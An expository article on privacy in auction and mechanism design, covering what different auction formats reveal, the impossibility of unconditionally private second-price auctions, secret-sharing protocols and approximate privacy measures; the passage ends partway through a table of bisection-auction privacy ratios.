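# Privacy and efficient implementation in mechanism design: the impossibility results and the responses to them

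## What is a mechanism, and who can learn what from it?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to set the rules of a collective decision when the people involved know things that the organiser does not. In an auction, the standard case, the seller would like the object to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know what it is worth to them. School admissions, commodity markets and votes on public projects have much the same structure. Most of the theory is about which rules give people a reason to act honestly on what they know. A smaller literature, which economists share with computer scientists, studies people who may not want others to have their information, even when honesty would pay.

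The central results of that literature are impossibility theorems. They show that many outcomes a designer would like cannot be reached without somebody (the organiser, another participant or an outsider) learning more than is desirable. The responses all involve trade-offs, and include asking fewer questions, computing under encryption, adding noise to the result and paying people for what they disclose.

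### Three bidders and a painting

Ann, Ben and Cara want the same painting. It is worth $5,000 to Ann, $3,000 to Ben and $2,000 to Cara, and each knows only their own value. A participant's *type* is the private information they have that bears on the outcome. Here a type is a single number, but for a student choosing among schools it would be a ranking of those schools.

The *designer* is whoever runs the mechanism and receives the answers, such as the auctioneer in an auction. A *choice rule* is the function from everyone's types to an outcome that the designer wants to carry out. One such rule gives the painting to the person with the highest type, at a price equal to the second-highest type. If Ann's type is 5 and the others' types are 3 and 2, she gets the painting for 3. A choice rule doesn't specify how to find out the types, so the designer also needs a *protocol*, a step-by-step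 exchange of questions and answers. The auctioneer could collect three sealed envelopes, or call out rising prices and watch who drops out. A *mechanism* specifies what participants may say or do and which outcome follows from each combination of their choices.

An outcome is *efficient* if it gives the participants the largest total value. Here that means Ann gets the painting. The price does not affect the total, since it only moves money from one person to another. Where no money changes hands, economists use a weaker test, that no other outcome would help one person without hurting another. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if participants do best by acting on their true types, and *strategy-proof* if this holds whatever the others do. It is *individually rational* if taking part leaves nobody worse off than staying out.

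In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) explains why bidders can safely bid their true values. Ann's bid affects whether she wins, but if she wins, she pays the higher of the two rival bids, *p*. If she bids her true value of 5, she wins exactly when *p* is below 5, which is when winning benefits her. If she bid 6, she would also win when *p* is between 5 and 6, but she would pay more than her value. If she bid 4, she would lose when *p* is between 4 and 5 and miss a gain. The auction is therefore strategy-proof. It is also efficient, and it is individually rational because the losers pay nothing and the winner never pays more than she bid.

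In a *first-price auction* the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. A bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even if she wins, so everyone bids less, and how much less depends on what they expect of their rivals. Suppose there are three bidders, and each thinks the other two values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. In equilibrium, each bids two-thirds of her value. To check this, let Ann have value *v* and bid *b* while the others follow the two-thirds rule. She beats a given rival when that rival's value is below 3*b*/2, which has probability 3*b*/20, so she beats both with probability (3*b*/20)². Her expected gain is therefore (*v* − *b*)(3*b*/20)², which is largest at *b* = 2*v*/3.

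So Ann bids 3.33, Ben 2 and Cara 1.33. Because the function is strictly increasing, the person with the highest value still wins, so the outcome is efficient. For the same reason, shading a bid does not conceal the value from anyone who knows the function, since they can work out the value by multiplying the bid by 1.5.

### Four ways to sell it

Each of the two pricing rules has a sealed-bid protocol and a moving-price protocol. In an *ascending auction*, the price rises until one bidder remains. Cara leaves at 2, Ben leaves at 3, and Ann buys the painting for 3, as she would with sealed second-price bids. In a *descending auction*, the price falls until someone accepts. Ann accepts at 3.33, the same amount she would bid in a sealed first-price auction, because while waiting she learns only that nobody has accepted yet, and her choice matters only in that case.

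So there are four formats but only two choice rules. In *Private From Whom?*, Gao and Tang (2026) compare what people learn in each format. They assume that bidders deal with the auctioneer one at a time, and that each sees only whether they won and what they must pay. The table applies this comparison to the painting and adds an outsider who reads a notice with the winner's name and the price.

| Format | Auctioneer learns | Ann, the winner, learns | Ben and Cara, the losers, learn | Outsider learns |
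|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-bid first-price | All three values: 5, 3 and 2 | Both other values are below 5 | Someone's value is above their own | Ann's value is 5; the others' are lower |
| Sealed-bid second-price | All three values: 5, 3 and 2 | The higher of the other two values is 3 | Someone's value is above their own | Ann's value is at least 3; the higher of the other two is 3 |
| Ascending | Ben's value is 3 and Cara's is 2; Ann's is above 3 | The higher of the other two values is 3 | Someone's value is above their own | Ann's value is at least 3; the higher of the other two is 3 |
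| Descending | Ann's value is 5; the other two are below 5 | Both other values are below 5 | The winner's value is 5 | Ann's value is 5; the others' are lower |

Of the two second-price formats, the rising-price auction is clearly more private than the sealed-bid auction, as Gao and Tang point out. The auctioneer stops asking once Ben leaves and so doesn't learn the top value, and nobody else learns more than they would with sealed bids.

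Switching from sealed bids to a descending auction is less satisfactory under the first-price rule. The auctioneer no longer learns what Ben and Cara would have paid. But once Ann accepts, the auctioneer has no reason to ask the other two anything further, and they can infer from the silence that someone took the painting at the last price they heard. They can then multiply that price, 3.33, by 1.5 to get Ann's value, whereas with sealed bids they would have learned only that they lost.

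The table depends heavily on who sees the notice. If Ben and Cara can read it too, a sealed first-price auction no longer hides Ann's value from them. Under the second-price rule, Cara can now work out that Ben's value is 3, because the price was 3, she did not bid 3, and Ann won. An ascending auction in an open room reveals even more, since everyone present sees Cara leave at 2 and Ben at 3.

### Why the theory prefers that everyone tell everything

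For a long time, researchers in mechanism design paid little attention to the differences in that table because of the *revelation principle*, a theorem that Allan Gibbard, Roger Myerson and others developed in the 1970s. According to this principle, any outcome a mechanism can reach in equilibrium can also be reached by a *direct* mechanism, in which each participant reports a type to the designer and does best by reporting the truth.

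The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium in which a participant with type *θ* follows the strategy *s*(*θ*). In a new mechanism, the designer asks for everyone's type and then plays the old mechanism on their behalf, using *s*. If Ann, whose type is *θ*, could gain by reporting a false type *θ′*, she could also have gained in the old mechanism by playing *s*(*θ′*) instead of *s*(*θ*), so *s*(*θ*) would not have been her equilibrium strategy. She therefore has no reason to lie, and truthful reports produce the old outcome.

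In the direct version of the first-price auction for the painting, the bidders report 5, 3 and 2, and the auctioneer charges the highest reporter two-thirds of her report. Ann pays 3.33, as before. The descending auction has the same direct version. The direct version of the ascending auction is the sealed second-price auction.

A theorist who wants to know whether any protocol could carry out a choice rule need only examine direct mechanisms, because if no direct mechanism works, no other protocol does either. But this simplification ignores how the designer gets the answer. The ascending auction and its direct version count as the same thing, although the auctioneer learns that Ann would have paid 5 only in the direct version. Since nothing seems lost by asking participants to report all their preferences, this became the default in the theory.

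The proof assumes that participants' payoffs depend only on the outcome, so it fails if they also care who knows their types. If Ann minds the auctioneer knowing her value, she may prefer outlasting Ben at a price of 3 to reporting 5 in an envelope, even though the outcome is the same. The designer often has no use for the extra information. Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, describe a low bidder in a strategy-proof auction who discloses her exact willingness to pay, although the auctioneer needed to know only that it was below some threshold. Cara is such a bidder, since the result would have been the same at any value under 3. Their other example is a student with low priority at the popular schools, who submits a complete ranking but would have ended up at the same school whatever it contained.

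Older work in the tradition of Leonid Hurwicz, one of the founders of mechanism design, used "privacy-preserving" to mean only that each person's messages depend on their own type and not on anyone else's. All four auctions meet this definition, including the two in which the auctioneer learns everything.

### Process, outcome and later use

The auctioneer learns Cara's value of 2 through the *process*, because it appears in her answers but not in the result. Ann learns Ben's value of 3 through the *outcome*, because it is the price she pays. Any harm Ben or Ann may suffer when somebody acts on such knowledge is a matter of *later use*. Most disagreements about privacy in mechanisms become clearer once one knows which of these three they concern.

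The choice rule *φ* divides the set of all possible lists of three values into regions, one for each outcome. "Ann wins and pays 3" is the region where Ann's value is at least 3 and the higher of the other two is exactly 3. Gao and Tang use the same device in general form. To carry out the rule, the auctioneer must be able to tell apart any two lists that lead to different outcomes, so the auctioneer must divide the set at least as finely as *φ* does. Any finer division is unnecessary. With sealed bids, the auctioneer learns the exact list, (5, 3, 2). The outcome alone would reveal only the region, so the process causes the rest of the bidders' privacy loss.

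In principle a designer can repair that loss completely, because nothing in the choice rule itself prevents it. An honest clerk could open the envelopes, work out the result, give each bidder only his or her own part of it, and then forget the rest. The outcome would be the same, and the auctioneer would never see the bids. Real clerks are hard to trust (Gao and Tang assume an auctioneer who cannot "commit to forget"), but cryptographic methods can take the clerk's place.

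The clerk cannot stop Ann from learning something from the outcome. She has to know what she owes, and the rule sets that amount equal to Ben's value, so she learns that one of her rivals had a value of 3. This is true under sealed bids, a rising price or any encryption, because it follows from *φ* alone. A mechanism can keep the price from outsiders and from Cara, but it can keep it from Ann only by charging her something else, which would change the choice rule.

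Suppose the auctioneer offers the painting to Ann at a fixed price of 4, and if she refuses, to Ben and then to Cara. If Ann buys, she learns nothing about the others. But if their values are 3.5, 3 and 2, nobody buys, and the painting stays with a seller who may have no use for it. Limiting what the outcome reveals can therefore reduce efficiency. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of each result, also gives up some efficiency, because it makes the result random.

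Later use is different again, because people who expect it may behave differently in the first auction. Suppose the same three people return a week later, with the same values, for a second painting. The auction is again sealed and second-price, but the auctioneer now sets a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which the painting will sell. Having seen Ann's bid of 5, the auctioneer sets it at 4.9. Ann gained 2 in the first week and gains 0.1 in the second. If she had bid 3.5 the first time, she would still have won at a price of 3. An auctioneer who again set the reserve 0.1 below her bid would have chosen 3.4, and she would have gained 1.6 in the second week.

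Lying would have raised Ann's total over the two weeks from 2.1 to 3.6, even though each week's auction taken alone is strategy-proof. The lie would have been risky, since she did not know Ben's value and might have lost the first painting to him. After an ascending auction, the auctioneer would have known only that Ann's value was above 3, so any higher reserve would have been a guess.

Rivals can use the information too. Gao and Tang cite work by Dirk Bergemann and Johannes Hörner on repeated auctions, in which minimal disclosure leads to an efficient equilibrium, while fuller disclosure allows an inefficient one with low revenue. So a seller who publishes all the bids to be open may earn less.

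### Do bidders mind in practice?

*Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn, 1990) started from the fact that hardly anyone used the second-price auction. Vickrey had shown that, when bidders are symmetric and risk-neutral and have independent values, this auction is strategy-proof and efficient and brings the seller the same average revenue as the familiar formats. Yet Lucking-Reiley recounts that there seemed to be no examples of the sealed version from before Vickrey's article, and that an extensive 1967 survey of bidding procedures did not mention it. After decades of further theory, Ausubel and Milgrom still called practical applications of Vickrey's design "rare at best".

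Rothkopf and his co-authors put much of the blame on fear of cheating and on bidders' reasons not to bid their true values. An auctioneer who has opened Ann's envelope can cheat by inventing a rival bid of 4.9 and collecting 4.9 instead of 3. The same trick gains nothing in a first-price auction, since Ann already pays what she bid.

The reasons for hiding one's value lie mostly outside the auction. In a passage that Gao and Tang quote, Rothkopf and colleagues report that business people they know are "reluctant to reveal their true costs or valuations". A true bid may show competitors how far ahead a firm's technology is, and show the firm's later negotiating partners exactly how much it can concede. The winner of an oil lease still has to hire drilling contractors and rigs, and a winning construction firm still has to negotiate with subcontractors and unions. This evidence is testimony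 from acquaintances, and an auction format can be rare for other reasons. But the explanation fits the theory closely, because the proof that honesty is best assumes bidders care only about the auction's outcome, and these bidders also care about what their bids reveal.

A designer may prefer not to learn the winner's value. According to Gao and Tang's summary of a 1994 article by John McMillan, New Zealand's sale of radio spectrum under second-price rules exposed a large gap between what the winner was willing to pay and what the winner paid, and the public criticised the government for it. The criticism was not entirely fair, because a second-price auction always produces some gap and the bids might well have been lower under a first-price rule, but this is hard to explain to taxpayers. In an ascending auction, the officials would have learned only that the winner's value exceeded the price,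 so the size of the gap would have stayed hidden. In a 2020 passage that Gao and Tang also quote, Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal say that one advantage of formats that hide the winner's value is that they let the auctioneer conceal "politically sensitive windfalls".

Texas and other states are suing Google over its online advertising business, including its second-price auctions for advertising space, and their allegations closely resemble the story of Ann's second painting. Haupt and Hitzig quote from the amended complaint of January 2022, which alleges that Google induced advertisers to bid their true values, then overrode the existing minimum prices on AdX, its advertising exchange, in order to "use advertisers' true value bids against them". According to the states, Google did this by secretly setting a minimum price for each buyer based on that buyer's earlier bids. If so, the advertisers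 were in Ann's position and would have done better to bid below their true values, which the second-price format is supposed to make unnecessary.

That remains an allegation. In June 2025 Sean Jordan, the federal judge in Texas, ruled that a jury should decide liability on several of the state-law claims, including Texas's, but not the federal antitrust claims or the size of any civil penalties, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). A month later he postponed the trial because a final judgment in the Justice Department's case against Google in Virginia might narrow the issues, Scarcella reported in *US judge delays Texas antitrust trial over Google digital ads*.

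The Virginia judge, Leonie Brinkema, found Google liable for illegal monopolisation in April 2025. On 2 September 2026 she refused to order a sale of AdX, accepted most of the proposed restrictions on Google's conduct and gave the two sides 30 days to submit a draft final judgment (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Coverage of the Texas case gives no new trial date. A finding that Google held a monopoly would not establish what it did with the bids.

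## Can participants work out the result among themselves and reveal nothing else?

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara know nobody they trust to act as the honest clerk. They could try exchanging messages under an agreed procedure until all three know who gets the painting and at what price, but nothing else. Whether such a procedure exists depends on the choice rule. *(Im)Possibility of Unconditionally Privacy-Preserving Auctions* (Brandt and Sandholm, 2004) gives one for the first-price rule and proves that none exists for the second-price rule with three or more bidders.

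### What counts as revealing nothing

The standard is *unconditional privacy*. There is no trusted party, and each pair of participants has a private channel. In each round, anyone may send anyone else a message computed from their own bid, their own coin flips and the messages they have received so far. Everyone follows the instructions, but afterwards they may analyze every message they saw with unlimited computing power and pool what they know with others. Privacy must hold against any coalition short of the whole group.

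Chor, Geréb-Graus and Kushilevitz (1994) state the requirement formally in *On the Structure of the Privacy Hierarchy*. If two lists of inputs agree on a coalition's own entries and lead to the same outcome, the messages the coalition sees must have the same probability distribution under both lists. The coalition may still work out whatever follows from the outcome and its own inputs. For example, if three colleagues compute the sum of their salaries, any two of them can subtract their own salaries from the total to get the third, and no protocol can prevent this.

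Doing without hard computations is a severe restriction, since most practical cryptography depends on them. But Brandt and Sandholm point out that nobody has proved these computations are hard, and that faster computers may expose old secrets. When they wrote, 512-bit RSA encryption keys were no longer considered secure, though they had been not long before. The assumption that everyone follows instructions is generous, but it strengthens the impossibility results, because a rule that participants cannot compute privately when they all follow instructions is no easier to compute privately when some cheat.

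### Sums are safe

Some computations do meet the standard. The cryptographer Josh Benaloh found a simple way for a group to add up secret numbers. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have the numbers 5, 3 and 2, and add them modulo 20, so that totals wrap round to 0 on reaching 20. Each person splits their number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the parts they hold and announces that sum.

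| | Ann holds | Ben holds | Cara holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Ann's 5 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Parts of Ben's 3 | 4 | 17 | 2 |
| Parts of Cara's 2 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| Announcement | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The announcements add up to 30, which is 10 modulo 20, the correct sum. Ben and Cara together can work out Ann's 5 by subtracting their own numbers from the total. They can also recover it, less easily, by subtracting the 4 and the 15 they sent her from her announced 10 and adding the 8 and the 6 she sent them. Ann alone learns only that the other two numbers add up to 5. The private channels are essential. Kreitz, in *A Zero-One Law for Secure Multi-Party Computation with Ternary Outputs*, notes that if every message is public, addition is no longer secure against coalitions of every size.

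For questions with a yes-or-no answer, sums are all there is. Chor and Kushilevitz (1991), in *A zero-one law for Boolean privacy*, proved that a group can compute such a function privately if and only if it has the form

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *B*₁(*x*₁) ⊕ *B*₂(*x*₂) ⊕ … ⊕ *B*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

where each *B* turns one person's input into a single bit and ⊕ is addition modulo 2. The bidders can therefore find out whether the number of people willing to pay more than 3 is odd, a fact of no use to anyone. They cannot privately find out whether anybody is willing to pay more than 3, because that is a logical OR: the answer is yes if at least one person's bit is 1. Chor and Kushilevitz also showed that tolerating a small leak and a small chance of a wrong answer doesn't enlarge the list of computable functions, which left others to ask how much has to leak.

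A veto is also an OR, so a committee cannot privately establish whether anyone objects. *Decentralized Voting with Unconditional Privacy* (Brandt and Sandholm, 2005) describes a protocol that comes close. Each objector enters a large random number, everyone else enters 0, and the group adds up the entries. A total of 0 means, with a tiny chance of error, that nobody objected. Members who did not object learn only the result, but an objector who sees a total different from their own number also learns that someone else objected.

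### The Corners Lemma

OR is awkward to compute privately because neither participant can safely speak first. Suppose Ann and Ben each hold a bit and want to know whether at least one of the bits is 1. If Ben's bit is 1, the answer is 1 whatever Ann holds, so Ben is not entitled to learn her bit. Ann doesn't know which bit Ben has, so she cannot safely say anything that depends on her own, and Ben has the same difficulty. With addition modulo 2, Ann can announce her bit, because Ben could always have deduced it from the answer and his own bit.

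The *Corners Lemma* extends this to functions with any number of outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben can compute a function *f* privately. Two possible inputs for Ann, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two for Ben, *y*₁ and *y*₂, give a square of four outcomes. If three of the corners, *f*(*x*₁, *y*₁), *f*(*x*₁, *y*₂) and *f*(*x*₂, *y*₁), equal *a*, then so does the fourth, *f*(*x*₂, *y*₂).

The proof starts from the fact that each message depends only on its sender's input and coin flips and on the conversation so far. The probability of an entire conversation *c* is therefore a product, *α*(*c*, *x*)·*β*(*c*, *y*), with one factor for Ann's messages and one for Ben's. When Ann holds *x*₁, the outcome is *a* for both *y*₁ and *y*₂, so she must not be able to tell them apart, and every conversation must be equally likely under both:

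*α*(*c*, *x*₁)·*β*(*c*, *y*₁) = *α*(*c*, *x*₁)·*β*(*c*, *y*₂).

For any conversation *c* that can occur at (*x*₁, *y*₁), this gives *β*(*c*, *y*₁) = *β*(*c*, *y*₂). The same reasoning for Ben, when he holds *y*₁, gives *α*(*c*, *x*₁) = *α*(*c*, *x*₂). So each of these conversations has the same probability at (*x*₂, *y*₂) as at (*x*₁, *y*₁). Their probabilities add up to 1, so only these conversations can occur at (*x*₂, *y*₂), and they all end with the announcement *a*.

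More recent work on two-person computation still relies on this kind of product. *Geometry of Secure Two-party Computation* (Basu, Khorasgani and colleagues, 2022) uses one to decide whether two people can privately compute a partly random result within a given number of rounds. The work of the 1980s had left that question open.

### Looking for an OR in a larger group

A larger group can be treated as two people, with one participant on one side and everybody else on the other. A protocol that is private against every coalition smaller than the whole group is also private between these two sides, so the Corners Lemma applies. A function is therefore not privately computable if there are two possible inputs for the one participant and two possible lists of inputs for the rest such that three of the four combinations give the same outcome and the fourth gives a different one. Cryptographers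 call this pattern an *embedded OR*. Gao and Tang use a related condition for auctions in which bidders observe only part of the outcome.

A majority vote among three people contains this pattern. If Ann votes for the first of two candidates, that candidate wins unless Ben and Cara both vote for the other, so three of the four combinations of Ben's and Cara's votes give one result and the fourth gives a different one. *Unconditional privacy in social choice* (Brandt and Sandholm, 2005) shows that the other common voting rules, including approval voting, the single transferable vote and the Borda count (which gives points by rank), fail in much the same way if the voters are to learn only the winner. It also proves a general version for rules that combine individual rankings into a collective one. Such a rule can have any three of the following properties, but not all four: no voter is a dictator,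 the group follows any preference that all its members share, extra support never hurts an alternative, and the voters can compute the result privately.

The test can only prove impossibility, because a function with no embedded OR may still be impossible to compute privately. For groups of more than two, nobody has a complete characterisation of which functions can be computed privately, so showing that one can be generally requires producing a protocol for it.

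### The first-price rule passes, slowly

A first-price auction has to establish the highest bid and who made it. Brandt and Sandholm found that each of these contains an embedded OR, so the bidders cannot privately compute even one of them. Both ORs are shown here for three bidders, with Ben bidding 1 throughout.

| Highest bid only | Cara bids 1 | Cara bids 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann bids 1 | 1 | 2 |
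| Ann bids 2 | 2 | 2 |

| Winner's name only | Cara bids 3 | Cara bids 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann bids 2 | Cara | Cara |
| Ann bids 4 | Ann | Cara |

Yet they can compute the pair. With the price added, the three cells marked "Cara" become "Cara at 3", "Cara at 5" and "Cara at 5", which removes the pattern. Publishing more makes privacy easier here because a protocol has to protect only what the outcome does not reveal.

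The protocol is a descending auction without an auctioneer. At each price, everyone announces whether they would pay it. When somebody accepts, the others learn the winner, the price, and that everyone else's bid was no higher, which follows from the result anyway. Brandt and Sandholm leave the treatment of ties open and accept that a tie may reveal a little more. All messages are public, so the bidders don't need private channels.

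The drawback is that the auction may take 2^*v* − 1 rounds if a bid takes *v* bits to write down, because there are 2^*v* possible prices. Twenty bits cover bids in cents up to about $10,000, which means more than a million rounds in the worst case. Flower and fish markets can finish descending auctions in reasonable time because the bidders are in one room watching one clock. Over a network, a programmer would want to use binary search, first asking who would pay at least half the maximum.

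Brandt and Sandholm proved that no private protocol is faster. They used a theory of two-person computation that Kushilevitz and Donald Beaver developed independently. In this theory, the two people narrow down a table of outcomes by cutting it into pieces. Ann can safely reveal which of two groups of rows her bid is in only if no column has the same outcome in both groups. The same condition, with rows and columns exchanged, applies to Ben. Two people can compute a table privately if and only if they can keep making safe cuts until only one outcome is left. Here is the first-price table for two bidders and four prices, with ties going to Ann.

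| | Ben bids 1 | Ben bids 2 | Ben bids 3 | Ben bids 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bids 1 | Ann at 1 | Ben at 2 | Ben at 3 | Ben at 4 |
| Ann bids 2 | Ann at 2 | Ann at 2 | Ben at 3 | Ben at 4 |
| Ann bids 3 | Ann at 3 | Ann at 3 | Ann at 3 | Ben at 4 |
| Ann bids 4 | Ann at 4 | Ann at 4 | Ann at 4 | Ann at 4 |

Ben cannot go first, because the bottom row is the same all the way across. Ann cannot separate her bids of 1, 2 and 3, because all three give "Ben at 4" in the last column. This rules out searching by halves. If Ann said that her bid was at least 3 and Ben had bid 4, he would learn something about her bid that his winning at 4 doesn't reveal. The only safe opening is for Ann to say whether her bid is 4. If it isn't, the only safe reply is for Ben to say whether his is 4, and then they face the same situation at 3. The only protocol that works for this table is therefore a descending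 auction. Adding bidders doesn't make a faster protocol possible, because Ben could turn a fast protocol for ten bidders into a fast one for two by playing the other eight himself, all with the lowest bid.

### The second-price rule fails at three bidders

Two bidders can also carry out the second-price rule by holding an ascending auction between themselves. This reveals who made the second-highest bid, but with two bidders everybody knows that anyway once they know who won.

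With three bidders, let Ann bid 3 while Ben and Cara each bid 1 or 2.

| | Cara bids 1 | Cara bids 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann bids 3, Ben bids 1 | Ann pays 1 | Ann pays 2 |
| Ann bids 3, Ben bids 2 | Ann pays 2 | Ann pays 2 |

Suppose a private protocol existed. If Ben has bid 2, Ann pays 2 whatever Cara bid, so Ann and Ben must not be able to tell whether Cara bid 1 or 2. If Cara has bid 2, she must not be able to tell whether Ben bid 1 or 2. By the Corners Lemma, Ann would then pay 2 even when Ben and Cara both bid 1. But under the rule she pays 1, so there is no such protocol. Adding bidders who bid 1 doesn't change the argument, so the proof covers any number of bidders from three upwards.

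Under the second-price rule, Ann wins and pays the higher of the two losing bids. Finding that maximum involves an OR, which causes the same problem as it did under the first-price rule. The bidders solved it there by publishing the name of whoever made the bid that set the price, but under the second-price rule that person is a loser, whose name isn't part of the outcome.

### Ways round the result

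Publishing the runner-up's name as well removes the embedded OR but does not help, according to *On the existence of unconditionally privacy-preserving auction protocols* (Brandt and Sandholm, 2008). An example with three bidders shows why. Each cell below gives the winner, the runner-up and the price.

| | Ann 7, Ben 5 | Ann 7, Ben 1 | Ann 3, Ben 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara 2 | Ann, Ben, 5 | Ann, Cara, 2 | Ann, Cara, 2 |
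| Cara 4 | Ann, Ben, 5 | Ann, Cara, 4 | Cara, Ann, 3 |
| Cara 6 | Ann, Cara, 6 | Ann, Cara, 6 | Cara, Ann, 3 |

No outcome appears more than twice, so there is no set of three matching corners. But nobody can safely speak first. Cara cannot separate 2 from 4, because they give the same outcome in the first column, or 4 from 6, because they give the same outcome in the last. Ann and Ben together cannot separate the first two columns, which have the same outcome in the bottom row, or the last two, which have the same outcome in the top row. No safe cut exists, so by the two-person theory there is no private protocol.

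The losers could instead be told only that they lost. This is possible with a clerk and sealed bids, but impossible without a clerk under either pricing rule. If Ann alone could learn the second price privately, she could then announce it, and all three would have computed it privately, which the table of 1s and 2s rules out. For the first-price rule, suppose Ben bids 1, Ann bids 2 or 4, and Cara bids 1 or 3. Cara wins and pays 3 if Ann bid 2 and she herself bid 3. In the other three cases she learns only that she lost, so this is again an embedded OR. The descending auction is therefore private only because everyone learns the outcome.

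Brandt and Sandholm showed that the impossibility holds even if the bidders protect only a single losing bid, as long as the protocol is *anonymous*, meaning that the published information stays the same if two losers swap bids. Suppose a fourth bidder, Dan, joins, and the protocol publishes the winner's name and all the bids in order except the third-highest. Ann bids 4, Cara bids 1, and Ben and Dan each bid 2 or 3. The published bids are 4, 3 and 1 unless Ben and Dan both bid 2, in which case they are 4, 2 and 1. The same construction works for any losing bid below the second-highest, which is public anyway as the price.

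One could also demand privacy only against coalitions up to a certain size, since protecting one bidder against the other nine might seem excessive. Chor and Kushilevitz proved that every yes-or-no function is either private against coalitions of any size or not private even against coalitions of half the group, so for these functions the weaker demand helps only if it is limited to coalitions smaller than half. Kreitz extended the result to functions with three outcomes, but some functions with more outcomes fall in between. For every size from half the group up to two short of all of it, Chor and colleagues constructed functions that are safe against coalitions of that size but not against coalitions one larger. The second-price rule isn't one of these in-between functions, because no protocol for it can withstand every coalition of half the bidders. Its embedded OR remains when the bidders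 are divided into two halves with Ben in one and Cara in the other.

Accepting an occasional wrong result is known not to help when there are only two people or when the function is yes-or-no. Brandt and Sandholm thought the same was probably true of auctions with more bidders but had no proof.

### Hiding only the winner's bid

One private protocol for the second-price rule is still possible. It is anonymous and hides only the highest bid. The price starts at 1 and rises one step at a time. At each price, everyone willing to pay it enters a 1, everyone else enters a 0, and the group adds up the entries with Benaloh's method. (The published version mistakenly reverses the inequality at this step.) The price keeps rising while the total is above 1. When the total falls to 1, the remaining bidder comes forward and pays the last price that another bidder was also willing to pay.

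For the painting, the totals at prices 1 to 4 are 3, 3, 2 and 1, so Ann wins and pays 3. Everyone now knows that the losing bids were 2 and 3, and that Ann would have paid at least 4. In an open ascending auction, they would also have seen who dropped out when. Hiding this is only a modest improvement with so few bidders, because Ben knows that the 3 was his and can infer that the 2 was Cara's. With fifty bidders, the list of losing bids would reveal much less about any one of them.

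### Why an honest majority changes everything

The impossibility no longer holds if fewer than half the participants ever pool their information. Two teams of cryptographers showed in 1988 that under this condition a group can privately compute any function with a finite number of possible inputs, not just the result of an auction.

Their method hides numbers in curves. Suppose no two of our three bidders collude. Ben draws a line whose slope is random and whose height at 0 is his secret number. He gives Ann the height at 1, keeps the height at 2 and gives Cara the height at 3. (All arithmetic is modulo a prime number.) Ann learns nothing about the secret from her one height, because a line through that point can have any height at 0. She would need a second height to work out the line. To add two secrets, each bidder adds the heights they hold for the two lines, and the results lie on a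 new line whose height at 0 is the sum of the secrets.

The bidders can multiply secrets in the same way, except that the product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three points to fix. The three bidders hold one point each, so they have just enough. An extra round of sharing turns the parabola back into a line, so they can continue calculating. If the protocol had to withstand two colluders, each secret would need a parabola to begin with, and the product of two parabolas takes five points to fix. In general, protection against *t* colluders requires at least 2*t* + 1 participants, so the colluders must be a minority.

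Unconditionally private protocols had no way to multiply. The OR of two bits *x* and *y* is *x* + *y* − *xy*, which contains a product, whereas their sum modulo 2 does not. With both addition and multiplication, the bidders can compute any rule, including the second-price rule, and learn only that Ann pays 3.

Bidders may be unwise to count on this, because they are rivals, some auctions attract only three or four of them, and collusion among bidders is an old problem. A breach would also leave no trace in the protocol, because the colluders send all the right messages and share what they know afterwards. Bidders unwilling to take that risk can instead rely on the assumption that certain computations are hard. Under assumptions of that kind, Brandt had already designed a three-round second-price protocol that is private against every coalition short of the whole group.

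## When perfect privacy is impossible, how much has to leak?

Two bidders can carry out the second-price rule without leaking anything by raising the price one step at a time. If bids are whole dollars from 0 to 1,023, this may take 1,023 steps, and Brandt and Sandholm showed that there is essentially no other perfectly private way. With three bidders, no perfectly private protocol exists, however slow. A designer who wants a faster protocol or has a third bidder therefore has to accept some leakage.

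Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Schapira (2009), in *Approximate Privacy*, introduced the *privacy approximation ratio*. It is the number of combinations of types that lead to the true outcome, divided by the number that remain possible for someone who has watched the whole protocol. If the outcome alone would leave 100 possibilities and the protocol leaves 20, the ratio is 5. A perfectly private protocol has a ratio of 1.

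### Cutting up a grid

Suppose only Ann and Ben are bidding, each value is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Ann wins ties. The second-price rule gives these outcomes:

| | Ben's value is 1 | Ben's value is 2 | Ben's value is 3 | Ben's value is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value is 1 | Ann pays 1 | Ben pays 1 | Ben pays 1 | Ben pays 1 |
| Ann's value is 2 | Ann pays 1 | Ann pays 2 | Ben pays 2 | Ben pays 2 |
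| Ann's value is 3 | Ann pays 1 | Ann pays 2 | Ann pays 3 | Ben pays 3 |
| Ann's value is 4 | Ann pays 1 | Ann pays 2 | Ann pays 3 | Ann pays 4 |

Each outcome fills a strip of cells. For example, "Ann pays 1" fills the first column, and "Ben pays 1" fills the rest of the top row. Each of Ann's answers rules out some rows, and each of Ben's rules out some columns, so a protocol always ends with a rectangle of cells that are still possible. The ratio is the size of the strip divided by the size of that rectangle.

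In an ascending auction, the auctioneer first asks Ben whether his value is above 1. If it isn't, Ann wins at 1 without answering anything, so the first column stays in one piece. Otherwise the auctioneer asks Ann the same question, then moves on to 2. Ben has to go first because Ann wins ties. The ascending auction never cuts a strip, so the ratio is 1 everywhere. Sealed bids split the grid into single cells, so the ratio is 4 throughout the first column and averages 44/16, or 2.75, over all 16 cells.

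A *bisection auction* uses binary search. The auctioneer asks both bidders whether their value is at least 3. If only one says yes, that bidder wins, and the auctioneer keeps halving the loser's range until the price is known. If both give the same answer, the auctioneer halves the range they share and asks again. Bidders do best to answer truthfully as long as the other does. The ratios are:

| | Ben's value is 1 | Ben's value is 2 | Ben's value is 3 | Ben's value is 4 |
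|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value is 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ann's value is 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann's value is 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
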